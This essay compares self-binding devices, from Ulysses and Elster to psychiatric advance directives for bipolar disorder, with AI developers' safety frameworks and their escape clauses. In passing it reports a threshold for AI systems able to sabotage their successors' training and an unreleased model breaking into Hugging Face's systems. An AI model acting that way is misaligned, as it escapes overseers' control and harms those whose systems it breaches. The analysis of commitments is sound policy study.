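# Should AI developers' safety commitments override their later judgment under pressure?

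## What does it mean to bind yourself in advance?

Self-binding means restricting one's own future choices because one expects to make them badly. Examples include putting the alarm clock across the room or joining a savings club that refuses early withdrawals. Economists and philosophers, who also call it precommitment, have studied it systematically since the mid-twentieth century. Some psychiatric patients use it when the stakes are higher, signing documents while well that ask clinicians to overrule their refusals in a future crisis. More recently, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have done something that looks similar. They have published rules on what they will do if their models become dangerous, including stopping work, but have kept the power to change those rules. For both the patients and the companies, someone eventually has to decide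 whether the earlier or the later decision counts.

### The parts of a self-binding device

The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Circe warns Odysseus that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and still get home, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and says that if he begs for release, they should "bind me more tightly still" (Samuel Butler's 1900 translation). He then plugs their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he signals to the men to free him, but they row faster and two of them add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of hearing.

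The story contains all five parts a self-binding device needs. The earlier decision is Ulysses' order to the crew, and the trigger that brings it into force is the song. The later refusal is his plea to be let go. The revocation rule, which settles whether and how the binding can end, is that pleas made during the song don't count and the ropes come off when the song is out of range. The enforcer is whoever can make the binding hold when the bound party wants release. Here that is the crew, who do this well partly because they cannot hear the song.

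Later in the same book, the crew bind themselves without an enforcer. They swear to leave the sun-god's cattle alone and live on the food Circe gave them, then land on his island. Contrary winds hold them there for a month, and the food runs out. Eurylochus, who tightened the ropes earlier, now argues that drowning would be better than starving. Odysseus has gone off to pray and fallen asleep, so nobody stops them from eating the cattle. Zeus wrecks the ship and drowns the crew. Enforcement can also fail because the enforcers can be replaced. In a forum post, *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, Ulysses is so taken with the song that, once untied, he recruits a new crew of ignorant sailors and turns back.

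Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* describes a modern example of binding oneself in advance, at a cocaine addiction centre in Denver. Doctors in treatment there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their licence. If a doctor tested positive for cocaine, the centre automatically sent the letter. A doctor could get the letter back by filing a notarised withdrawal, but only after two weeks, which was longer than a craving would last. Anyone who cancelled the withdrawal in the meantime had to start the two weeks again. Many patients filed withdrawals, but none let the two weeks run out.

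### Resolutions, promises and bindings

A resolution is a decision that nothing outside the mind enforces. A smoker who decides on New Year's Eve to quit can change his mind on 2 January with no consequence beyond embarrassment. Jon Elster, a social theorist whose 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* is the usual starting point on the subject, excluded resolutions from self-binding for this reason. On his account, a person who binds herself must start some causal process in the external world. She can remove the tempting option, penalize it, reward the alternative, put a delay between choosing and getting, or avoid the cues that trigger the desire. Paglieri (2012), in *Ulysses' will*, counts such external constraints as proper self-control, though not as willpower.

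Promises have outside support because someone else has a claim to performance. If you finance my business and I promise to repay you, you will come after me if I don't, but you can also release me from the promise. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his account of self-command on this power of release. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, explains that a promise needs an addressee, who can always release the person who made it. A promise to oneself is therefore empty in law, because whoever wants to break it can also waive it. Borrowing a word from the legal scholar Charles Fried, Schelling calls this one-sided commitment a vow and observes that it "has no standing at law". He adds the practical difficulty that if I vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, no creditor will notice when I stop.

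Self-binding is meant to protect the binder's own aims, as a resolution is, but like a promise it also involves somebody or something outside. Ulysses, for example, has his crew promise to ignore his later orders. The person who receives a promise can ordinarily waive it, but this promise is useless if Ulysses can. Schelling asks whether people who make such a promise must keep it against the recipient's express wishes, or whether they even may. A company's published safety rule could be a resolution, a promise or a binding, depending on who besides the company can keep it in force.

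In *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), the philosopher Verbeek argues that people can bind themselves without external devices, because a decision itself gives them a reason to follow it. He retells the story with an office worker called Ulysses who has to walk past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses decides beforehand to go home, knowing that he will prefer a beer when his friends call out. People settle such matters in advance because they have limited time and make last-minute mistakes. A settled plan rules out some options, and they have reason not to reopen it unless they learn something new. On this view, going into the bar would be irrational, which explains why we would find fault with Ulysses if he did. Verbeek accepts that he still could, so a sound earlier decision can have authority over a later one without preventing it.

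### A preference that reverses

Binding is most clearly needed in cases of time inconsistency, where a plan is best when made but the planner will later want to drop it despite having learned nothing new. Elster illustrates this with a choice between a reward of 10 units at time 5 and a reward of 30 at time 10. Suppose a person values a reward *d* periods away at its size divided by (1 + *d*), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. At time 0, the smaller reward is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the larger is worth 30/11, or 2.73. Both values rise as time passes, but the value of the earlier reward rises faster.

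| Time | Present value of 10 at time 5 | Present value of 30 at time 10 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2.73 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 30 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 30 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 4.29 | 10 |

The preference flips at time 3.5. Elster compares this to calling the dentist on 1 March to book a visit for 1 April, then cancelling on 30 March with the excuse of a made-up funeral. The flip depends on how the person discounts delayed rewards. Someone who cut a reward's value by a fixed percentage for each period of waiting would always value the 30 at the same multiple of the 10, so they would never switch.

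The same figures show how much it can be worth to bind yourself in advance. At time 0, someone who foresees the reversal expects to end up with the 10, which is worth 1.67 to her now. A device that guaranteed her the 30 would raise this to 2.73, so she should value the device at 1.06. At time 4, she would value having it removed at 0.71, even though she has learned nothing in between except that time has passed.

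### Learning and distortion

Other changes of mind come from new information. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to forfeit money whenever an informer catches him with a cigarette. The smoker then discovers that he is terminally ill, or someone develops harmless tobacco, or new research shows that he in particular is not susceptible to the harm. In each case he has learned something that bears on whether the plan still makes sense, and holding him to it would serve nobody. By contrast, when a smoker lights up because a friend across the table has just done so, the facts about tobacco haven't changed, but the situation has changed how much weight he gives them. Elster lists several causes of such temporary reversals besides the approach of a reward, including cues in the surroundings, strong emotion and drink.

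The rest of the argument depends on this distinction between learning and distortion. Someone who learns something new has a claim to be released from her commitment, but the commitment was meant for someone whose situation distorts her judgment. A rough test is whether the earlier self would have made an exception if told the new fact in advance. The smoker would have made one for terminal illness, but the dental patient would not have made one for the appointment being two days away, since he knew on 1 March that this would happen.

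The test is hard to apply, partly because distortion can affect beliefs as well as preferences. Elster describes a man who decides before a party to have only two drinks so that he can drive home safely. When he wants a third, he tells himself, against the evidence, that it won't affect his driving. He cares about safety as much as before, but his factual belief has changed, and the change feels to him like a discovery. The Sirens' lure is similar. Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy, in their edition of the Odyssey for Dickinson College Commentaries, stress that the Sirens promise Odysseus special knowledge and say that whoever listens will go on his way knowing more. A captain who shouted to his crew that he had just learned something important would be repeating what the Sirens had told him.

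Pressure can teach people something new and distort their judgment at the same time. Schelling opens his lecture with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Until the iron touches him, Ahab is lucid, knows what will happen if the wound is left alone, and begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, since he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. He later doubted that thanks prove anything, because the man giving them no longer faces the iron. Someone who agrees to an agonising treatment and changes his mind halfway through has learned what the pain is like, which nobody could have told him in advance, but the pain is also overwhelming his judgment. The starving crew on the sun-god's island are in a similar position. Their oath assumed they had food.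 Hunger gave them a real reason to reconsider it, but also made the god's anger easy to discount.

A person's values can also change while they still see the facts clearly. Verbeek's example is an 11-year-old boy who finds girls repellent and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Like Ulysses, he can predict that his preferences will reverse, but it would be silly for him to bind himself to a life without girls, because he has no reason to think that his 16-year-old self will judge worse. So predicting a change of mind does not by itself justify binding yourself; you also need grounds for distrusting your later judgment.

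The earlier self is not always the better judge either. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) recalls that as a boy, inspired by a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made the decision each evening while he was warm, then suffered during the night, when he was too cold to fetch the blanket. Schelling remarks that it is easy to be brave when the danger is remote. Someone who writes a rule in comfort may likewise not know how hard it will be to keep.

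In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" Homer's crew can rely on Circe's warning, but most people who enforce a commitment have no comparable authority to consult.

### Directives and safety frameworks

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person states, while well, how they want to be treated in a future mental health crisis. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, also asks clinicians to overrule the signer's own refusal. It differs from other directives, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), in that the signer consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances for which they wrote it. The paper's main example is bipolar disorder, in which people may lose the capacity to make treatment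 decisions during a manic episode and regain it afterwards. For example, a woman who has twice emptied her bank account while manic might write, with her psychiatrist, that if she stops sleeping and starts giving money away, the hospital should admit her even if she insists that she has never felt better. When Potthoff and colleagues asked one service user in Germany how such treatment would look in retrospect, the person alluded to Homer's Ulysses: "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak". Whether clinicians may rightly treat someone who is refusing is a separate ethical question.

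A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing for, and responding to, catastrophic risks from its models. It consists largely of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a model has a stated capability, it will have stated safeguards in place or delay until it does. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which such a commitment takes effect. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, described the idea in general terms in September 2023, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* uses bioweapons as an example. Suppose tests show that a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. The developer would then need to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and it would not deploy the model, even internally, until it had done so. It would also need to make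 sure that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. If it couldn't, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security had caught up. This last step is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until safeguards catch up.

Like the ship example, a framework has a clear earlier decision and a trigger. But unlike mania, the trigger in the psychiatric case, reaching a capability threshold is evidence about the danger of a model, not about whether the people in charge have lost their judgment. The other parts are less settled. METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer set the commitment aside if rivals' continued work poses an unacceptable risk. It also asked that outsiders be able to check compliance, and that companies not change their policies in a rushed or opaque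 way. It did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough to contain the risks.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. A competitor is about to release something similar, investors are waiting, and the company's leaders conclude that their earlier safety commitment no longer makes sense. If they are only pretending to believe this, they are acting in bad faith. The case is harder if they are sincere. They may have learned that the danger is smaller than they once thought, or that stopping alone would achieve nothing. They may also be like someone who resolved to stop at two drinks and now wants a third. They would give much the same reasons either way. Should their earlier judgment prevail, or their current one?

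## What have AI developers promised, and what lets them out?

Whether those leaders would be breaking their word depends on what they promised. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the oldest and strictest promise in its first safety framework, published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The promise held whatever other companies did.

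### Anthropic

Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026, arguing that if only one developer stopped, the least careful companies would set the pace. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has the same division and four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help people with a basic science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the next if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating how their successors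 are trained. The last, on automated research, is met if models could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has contributed to doubling the pace of AI progress.

Under the recommendations, a developer at the automated-research threshold should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with full access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish reports that outsiders review. It does not guarantee how safe such a model would be. At the lowest weapons threshold, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers that guard against weapons-related use.

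Much of what Anthropic now promises to do regardless of its rivals is disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they have no veto. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

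### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, kept a duty to halt in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks three kinds of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

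OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". Read literally, this halt ends when OpenAI specifies the safeguards, whether or not they work. Another passage narrows this loophole by requiring that the safeguards also sufficiently minimize the risk during development. But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard.

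A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that another unreleased model had by then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

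OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a second document, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

### The Seoul commitments and three other developers

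In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework setting thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Like Anthropic's 2023 promise, this commitment covers development and makes no exception for what competitors do. However, the companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model stays below them.

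Later frameworks repeat this promise to different degrees. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said that when a model reached a "critical capability level" for misuse, it would review the case for the model's safety before releasing it. For capabilities that could speed up AI research, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical-risk one until it had reduced the danger. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

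| Developer and date of text | Trigger | What must follow | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds | Planned protections and risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | Release, internal use and, in those situations, development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Adequate safeguards before release; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified them | Release at High, with security controls during development; development at Critical |
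| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels | Safety review and stronger security | Release, and some internal use |
| Meta, February 2025 | High or critical risk | No release if high; a stop if critical | Release and development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on set tests | Scores below stated limits | Release |

### Changing the text

All five companies can amend their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model may go ahead, and they also propose changes to the rules for that decision. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates to the Preparedness Framework. The company's lawyers oversee changes to the legal framework, two boards or their committees receive the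 important ones for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update. Neither company's published procedure includes a waiting period like the one for the doctors in Denver.

A developer can change what a promise requires without amending the promise itself, by changing a definition. Anthropic has revised its automated-research threshold twice since February 2026. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, that year's progress amounts to a factor of nine, and two such years in one would amount to a factor of 81.

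In July, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold under this test if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the point where progress starts to feed on itself, and that a steady trend might well continue. That may be right, but moving the threshold also changes when Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply. Amendments can also tighten the rules. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

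Some of the company's newer measures are not in version 3.4. In November 2026, its chief executive announced several voluntary steps. The company hopes to formalize them over time (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One of the steps is an experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Unless Anthropic writes the wait into the policy, it can drop the wait without amending anything.

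### Clauses about competitors

METR's 2023 escape clause would let a developer exceed its own limits in response to reckless rivals, but only under strict conditions. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the risks from its rivals' work, including lobbying intensively for regulation. While continuing, it would have to work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

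The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would have to be clear that the catastrophic risks were immediate and came from its own systems as well as from others'. Few executives would want to tell a government that about their own product. A company that used the clause as a convenient excuse would still have to make these damaging admissions.

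OpenAI's 2025 clause lets the company lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its announcement would therefore be almost the opposite of the one METR wanted, in which a developer would say that it was doing something dangerous.

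Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the adjustment clause's conditions to this step. A rival's careless release could therefore make safeguards look sufficient when they otherwise would not, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard.

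Anthropic's commitment depends partly on its competitors. In an appendix, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily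 a delay.

These conditions leave out the hardest case. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, and a rival with weak safeguards is a month behind. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases like this, and its policy has explicitly allowed it to since April, but it has not committed to doing so.

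The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it can confirm that a competitor has behaved badly, so they still apply when it is unsure what rivals are doing. Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has good evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

Anthropic has a procedure for going ahead because its competitors are. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high but argues that its own models add relatively little to it, it must use its risk report to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses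 significant risks in absolute terms. This promise is closer to METR's clause than anything in OpenAI's text, though admitting a significant risk is milder than declaring that one's work is no longer safe.

Google DeepMind and Meta give themselves similar leeway in fewer words. Google DeepMind said that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Meta reserved its critical category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor has already released a model that could enable the same outcome, Meta's model arguably falls outside that category.

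### Terms that leave room for judgment

A company can also keep a promise by deciding that it has met the standard. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means in practice to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The framework lists factors for the Safety Advisory Group to weigh and examples of possible safeguards. But OpenAI warns that the examples are not a definitive checklist, and it gives no general figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

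Leaders who badly want to release a model could apply such a standard sincerely and still get it wrong, as Elster's drinker did with his third drink. Anthropic's terms "strong argument" and "significant lead" carry the same risk. The company defends this flexibility by saying that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and says third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

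The triggers can be just as uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the research thresholds then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. xAI's numerical limits avoid this problem because anyone with the test results can see whether a model passed. But a precise limit can still be lenient, and a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would meet xAI's standard for honesty.

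In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The totals ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. They found that almost none of the frameworks set capability thresholds for pausing development. Amazon's 2025 framework, for example, centres on a promise not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. A company can keep that promise while continuing to train more dangerous models.

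## When may a patient's earlier instructions overrule a later refusal?

AI developers have kept several ways to get out of their safety commitments. By contrast, some people with bipolar disorder expect to refuse treatment later and want their earlier instructions to overrule that refusal, which they need a doctor's help to arrange. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes one of them, a man called P.

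P is 48 and used to work as an electrician. He has had manic episodes since early adulthood, each lasting a few months, and has been in hospital about twenty times. Between episodes he is well, stays close to his two grown-up children and pursues an interest in music. During one episode, people took his car and everything in his flat, including the bed.

P's family often notice when an episode is starting and tell his doctors. But at that stage he usually refuses treatment and seems to be in control, so he doesn't meet the threshold for compulsory treatment until he is much worse. "They'll leave me on the street, to get worse and worse," he says.

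For three years, P has asked his doctors, while well, to admit him by force as soon as an episode begins. He has told them to look for fast speech, irritability, grand ideas about himself, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He has had compulsory treatment before and hates it, but he thinks waiting harms him more.

Suppose P's doctors agree to a self-binding directive on these terms. Some months later he is talking fast, quoting the Bible and packing for a trip. They offer to admit him to hospital, and he refuses, saying he remembers the directive but has changed his mind. May they admit him anyway?

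### Has he lost the capacity to decide?

Doctors must ordinarily accept a refusal from a patient with decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. The most widely accepted reason for overruling P is that he has lost this capacity.

Mania can take away capacity without making someone confused. P might correctly explain what the hospital would do and what could happen if he stayed out of it, yet be unable to see that any of this applied to him. Gergel and Owen report that people who lose capacity in mania typically lose the ability to apply information to themselves and the awareness that they are ill. Looking back on his episodes, P says everything seemed so real that he thought he was well and everyone else had the diagnosis wrong.

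In one cited study, 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. Patients often regain capacity in about a month. But the people in the study were already ill enough to be in hospital, and P wants his doctors to act earlier, when he may still be able to decide.

For this reason, Gergel and Owen would not allow forced treatment on the warning signs alone. When the signs appeared, doctors would first offer treatment. If P refused, they would assess his capacity at once, taking into account what he had written, and admit him only if he had lost capacity. A doctor who had never met P and had not read his directive might see a cheerful man with strong religious views, without knowing that P himself regards such religious talk as a symptom.

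Gergel and Owen contrast this with a Dutch directive for a woman with bipolar disorder, which authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment if she showed two of eight signs. The signs included inviting people to dinner and buying presents, which she might also do when well.

The people whom Potthoff and colleagues interviewed in Germany worried that doctors could wrongly judge that a patient had or lacked capacity, and suggested having more than one psychiatrist assess it.

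If P has lost capacity, his refusal does not settle what should happen. But that alone doesn't give the directive authority, because the doctors could set aside both the refusal and the directive and do what they think is best for him.

### Why should the earlier wish count?

On one view, called precedent autonomy, a person's earlier competent wishes have authority over their later treatment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for it, mostly with dementia in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying oneself and avoiding boredom, from critical interests, which are met when what one cares about becomes a reality. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake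 even after he dies.

Dworkin thought critical interests matter more, and people keep them even when they can no longer understand them. During mania, P may enjoy giving his things away, and he would hate the ward. But he also has a critical interest in keeping his home and being a responsible father, which the directive protects.

Dworkin valued autonomy because it lets people live by their own character and convictions, not only because it makes them better off. *The problem of value change* illustrates this with smokers, whose choice we respect even though they know it is bad for them. On this view, P's doctors should follow the directive because it is part of how he has chosen to run his life, and not just because he would have more furniture left after the episode.

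The philosopher John Davis relies less on the past. He argues that doctors respect someone's autonomy by helping them shape their circumstances over time, not only by giving them what they want at the moment. P will live with the results of an episode long after it ends, and planning for it gives him more control over his life as a whole. Davis applies this argument even to patients who still have capacity when they refuse, which is much harder to defend.

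### The patient in front of the doctor

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that doctors can affect only a patient's present and future. A woman who prizes her intellect might sign a directive against prolonging her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she may no longer mind what she has lost, and she may enjoy gardening and listening to music. On Dresser's view, her doctors should not sacrifice those pleasures to a concern she no longer has.

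Dworkin would answer that she still has a critical interest in avoiding such a life. Other philosophers think he dismisses her present wishes too easily. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that people with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still value family ties, even if they are too confused to act on them, and that these current values should guide their care. Seana Shiffrin argues that the ability to control one's experiences by making choices deserves protection in itself.

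Dresser's objection has less force against P's directive, because P will be well again in the months after the episode and may then find his flat empty. A doctor who thinks only of P's present and future therefore still has reason to admit him. *Why have I not been told about this?*, a survey of people with bipolar disorder, points to another difference. People who write directives about dementia have never experienced it and are unlikely to regain capacity once they lose it, whereas P has recovered from many episodes. Shiffrin's point still applies, though. Even if the doctors are right to admit P, they are stopping him from acting on his own choices, which is a reason to use as little force as possible.

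Dresser also draws on some theories of personal identity, under which a person continues to exist only while their psychology is continuous enough. If dementia breaks that continuity, the patient is a new person, and whoever signed the directive had no right to decide for her. Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, held that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but conceded that he would have to abandon many of his arguments if this were wrong.

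Others have tried to make a directive's authority depend less on identity. *Research Advance Directives* argues that if identity consists only of continuities between earlier and later selves, a directive can have authority even if the signer and the patient are not strictly the same person. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that our concern for our future selves should weaken as our psychological connection to them does. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* concludes from this that a dementia directive loses authority as the patient's psychological connection to the signer weakens.

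People who know P say that he is a "different person" when manic, and he agrees. If that were literally true, it would undermine his directive, because nobody can sign away someone else's freedom. But during an episode P still knows who he is and remembers his life, including his earlier episodes. Anyone defending his directive has to say that mania changes him enough for doctors to distrust his refusal, but not enough to make him someone else. Mania fits that description better than advanced dementia does.

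### Lasting values

Gergel and Owen think the important change is that P's choices reflect his lasting values less when he is manic. He cares about his family, safety and belongings when well, but stops acting as though they matter during mania. Gergel and Owen treat the values a person holds consistently over time as that person's own, and mania as an interruption. On this authenticity-based view, the directive reflects P's own values better than his refusal does.

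They reject the usual comparison with weakness of will. Elster gives the example of an academic who takes his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. He feels torn at the party, and his wife's presence can hold him back. P says he feels no such conflict when manic, so a deterrent would not hold him back.

*Binding the Self* (2023) uses a similar idea to limit self-binding, arguing that an earlier decision has authority only if it expresses a person's enduring values better than her later decision does. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* likewise argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only her current desires.

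Much then depends on whether P still has his ordinary values during an episode. It seems reasonable to say he does, since he goes back to them when he recovers, much as a father still loves his children when he is asleep or drunk. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost her old values for good. This limit would therefore allow P's directive but rule out some directives about dementia.

In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) doubt that anyone can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic. Assuming that it is the one in the directive takes for granted what needs to be proved. People's values change, and a destructive wish can be as much their own as a prudent one. Lundahl and colleagues suspect that observers first judge a choice to be harmful and then call it inauthentic for that reason.

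P can answer that he has been through many episodes, has returned to the same values afterwards, and has kept asking for earlier treatment. Someone who had been manic only once could not give this answer with the same confidence.

### The disability-rights objection

Another objection is that P has the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to capacity assessments and involuntary treatment. It regards mental capacity as a controversial concept that depends on social and political context, and considers it discriminatory to deny people's decisions legal force because they are judged to lack capacity. But the committee also supports everyone's right to plan ahead.

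Gergel and Owen reply that P never stops being a holder of rights, but is sometimes unable to make a particular decision. They argue that refusing him a directive for the sake of his autonomy stops him from using that autonomy to protect himself.

This does not fully answer the charge of discrimination, because people without a psychiatric diagnosis also make disastrous decisions, and nobody locks them up in advance to prevent it. Some reformers would base mental health laws on impaired capacity instead of diagnosis and risk. That would partly answer the charge, because the same test would then apply to every patient.

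### What people with bipolar disorder think

In 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed responses from 932 people who said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. When asked whether it was a good idea for advance care plans to hold even if the person no longer agreed with them during an episode, 77 per cent said definitely or probably yes, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent said no.

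The researchers also studied written explanations from 565 of these people. Of this group, 82 per cent supported self-binding, 12 per cent opposed it and 7 per cent were ambivalent. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason or concern | Supporters (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking is still valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
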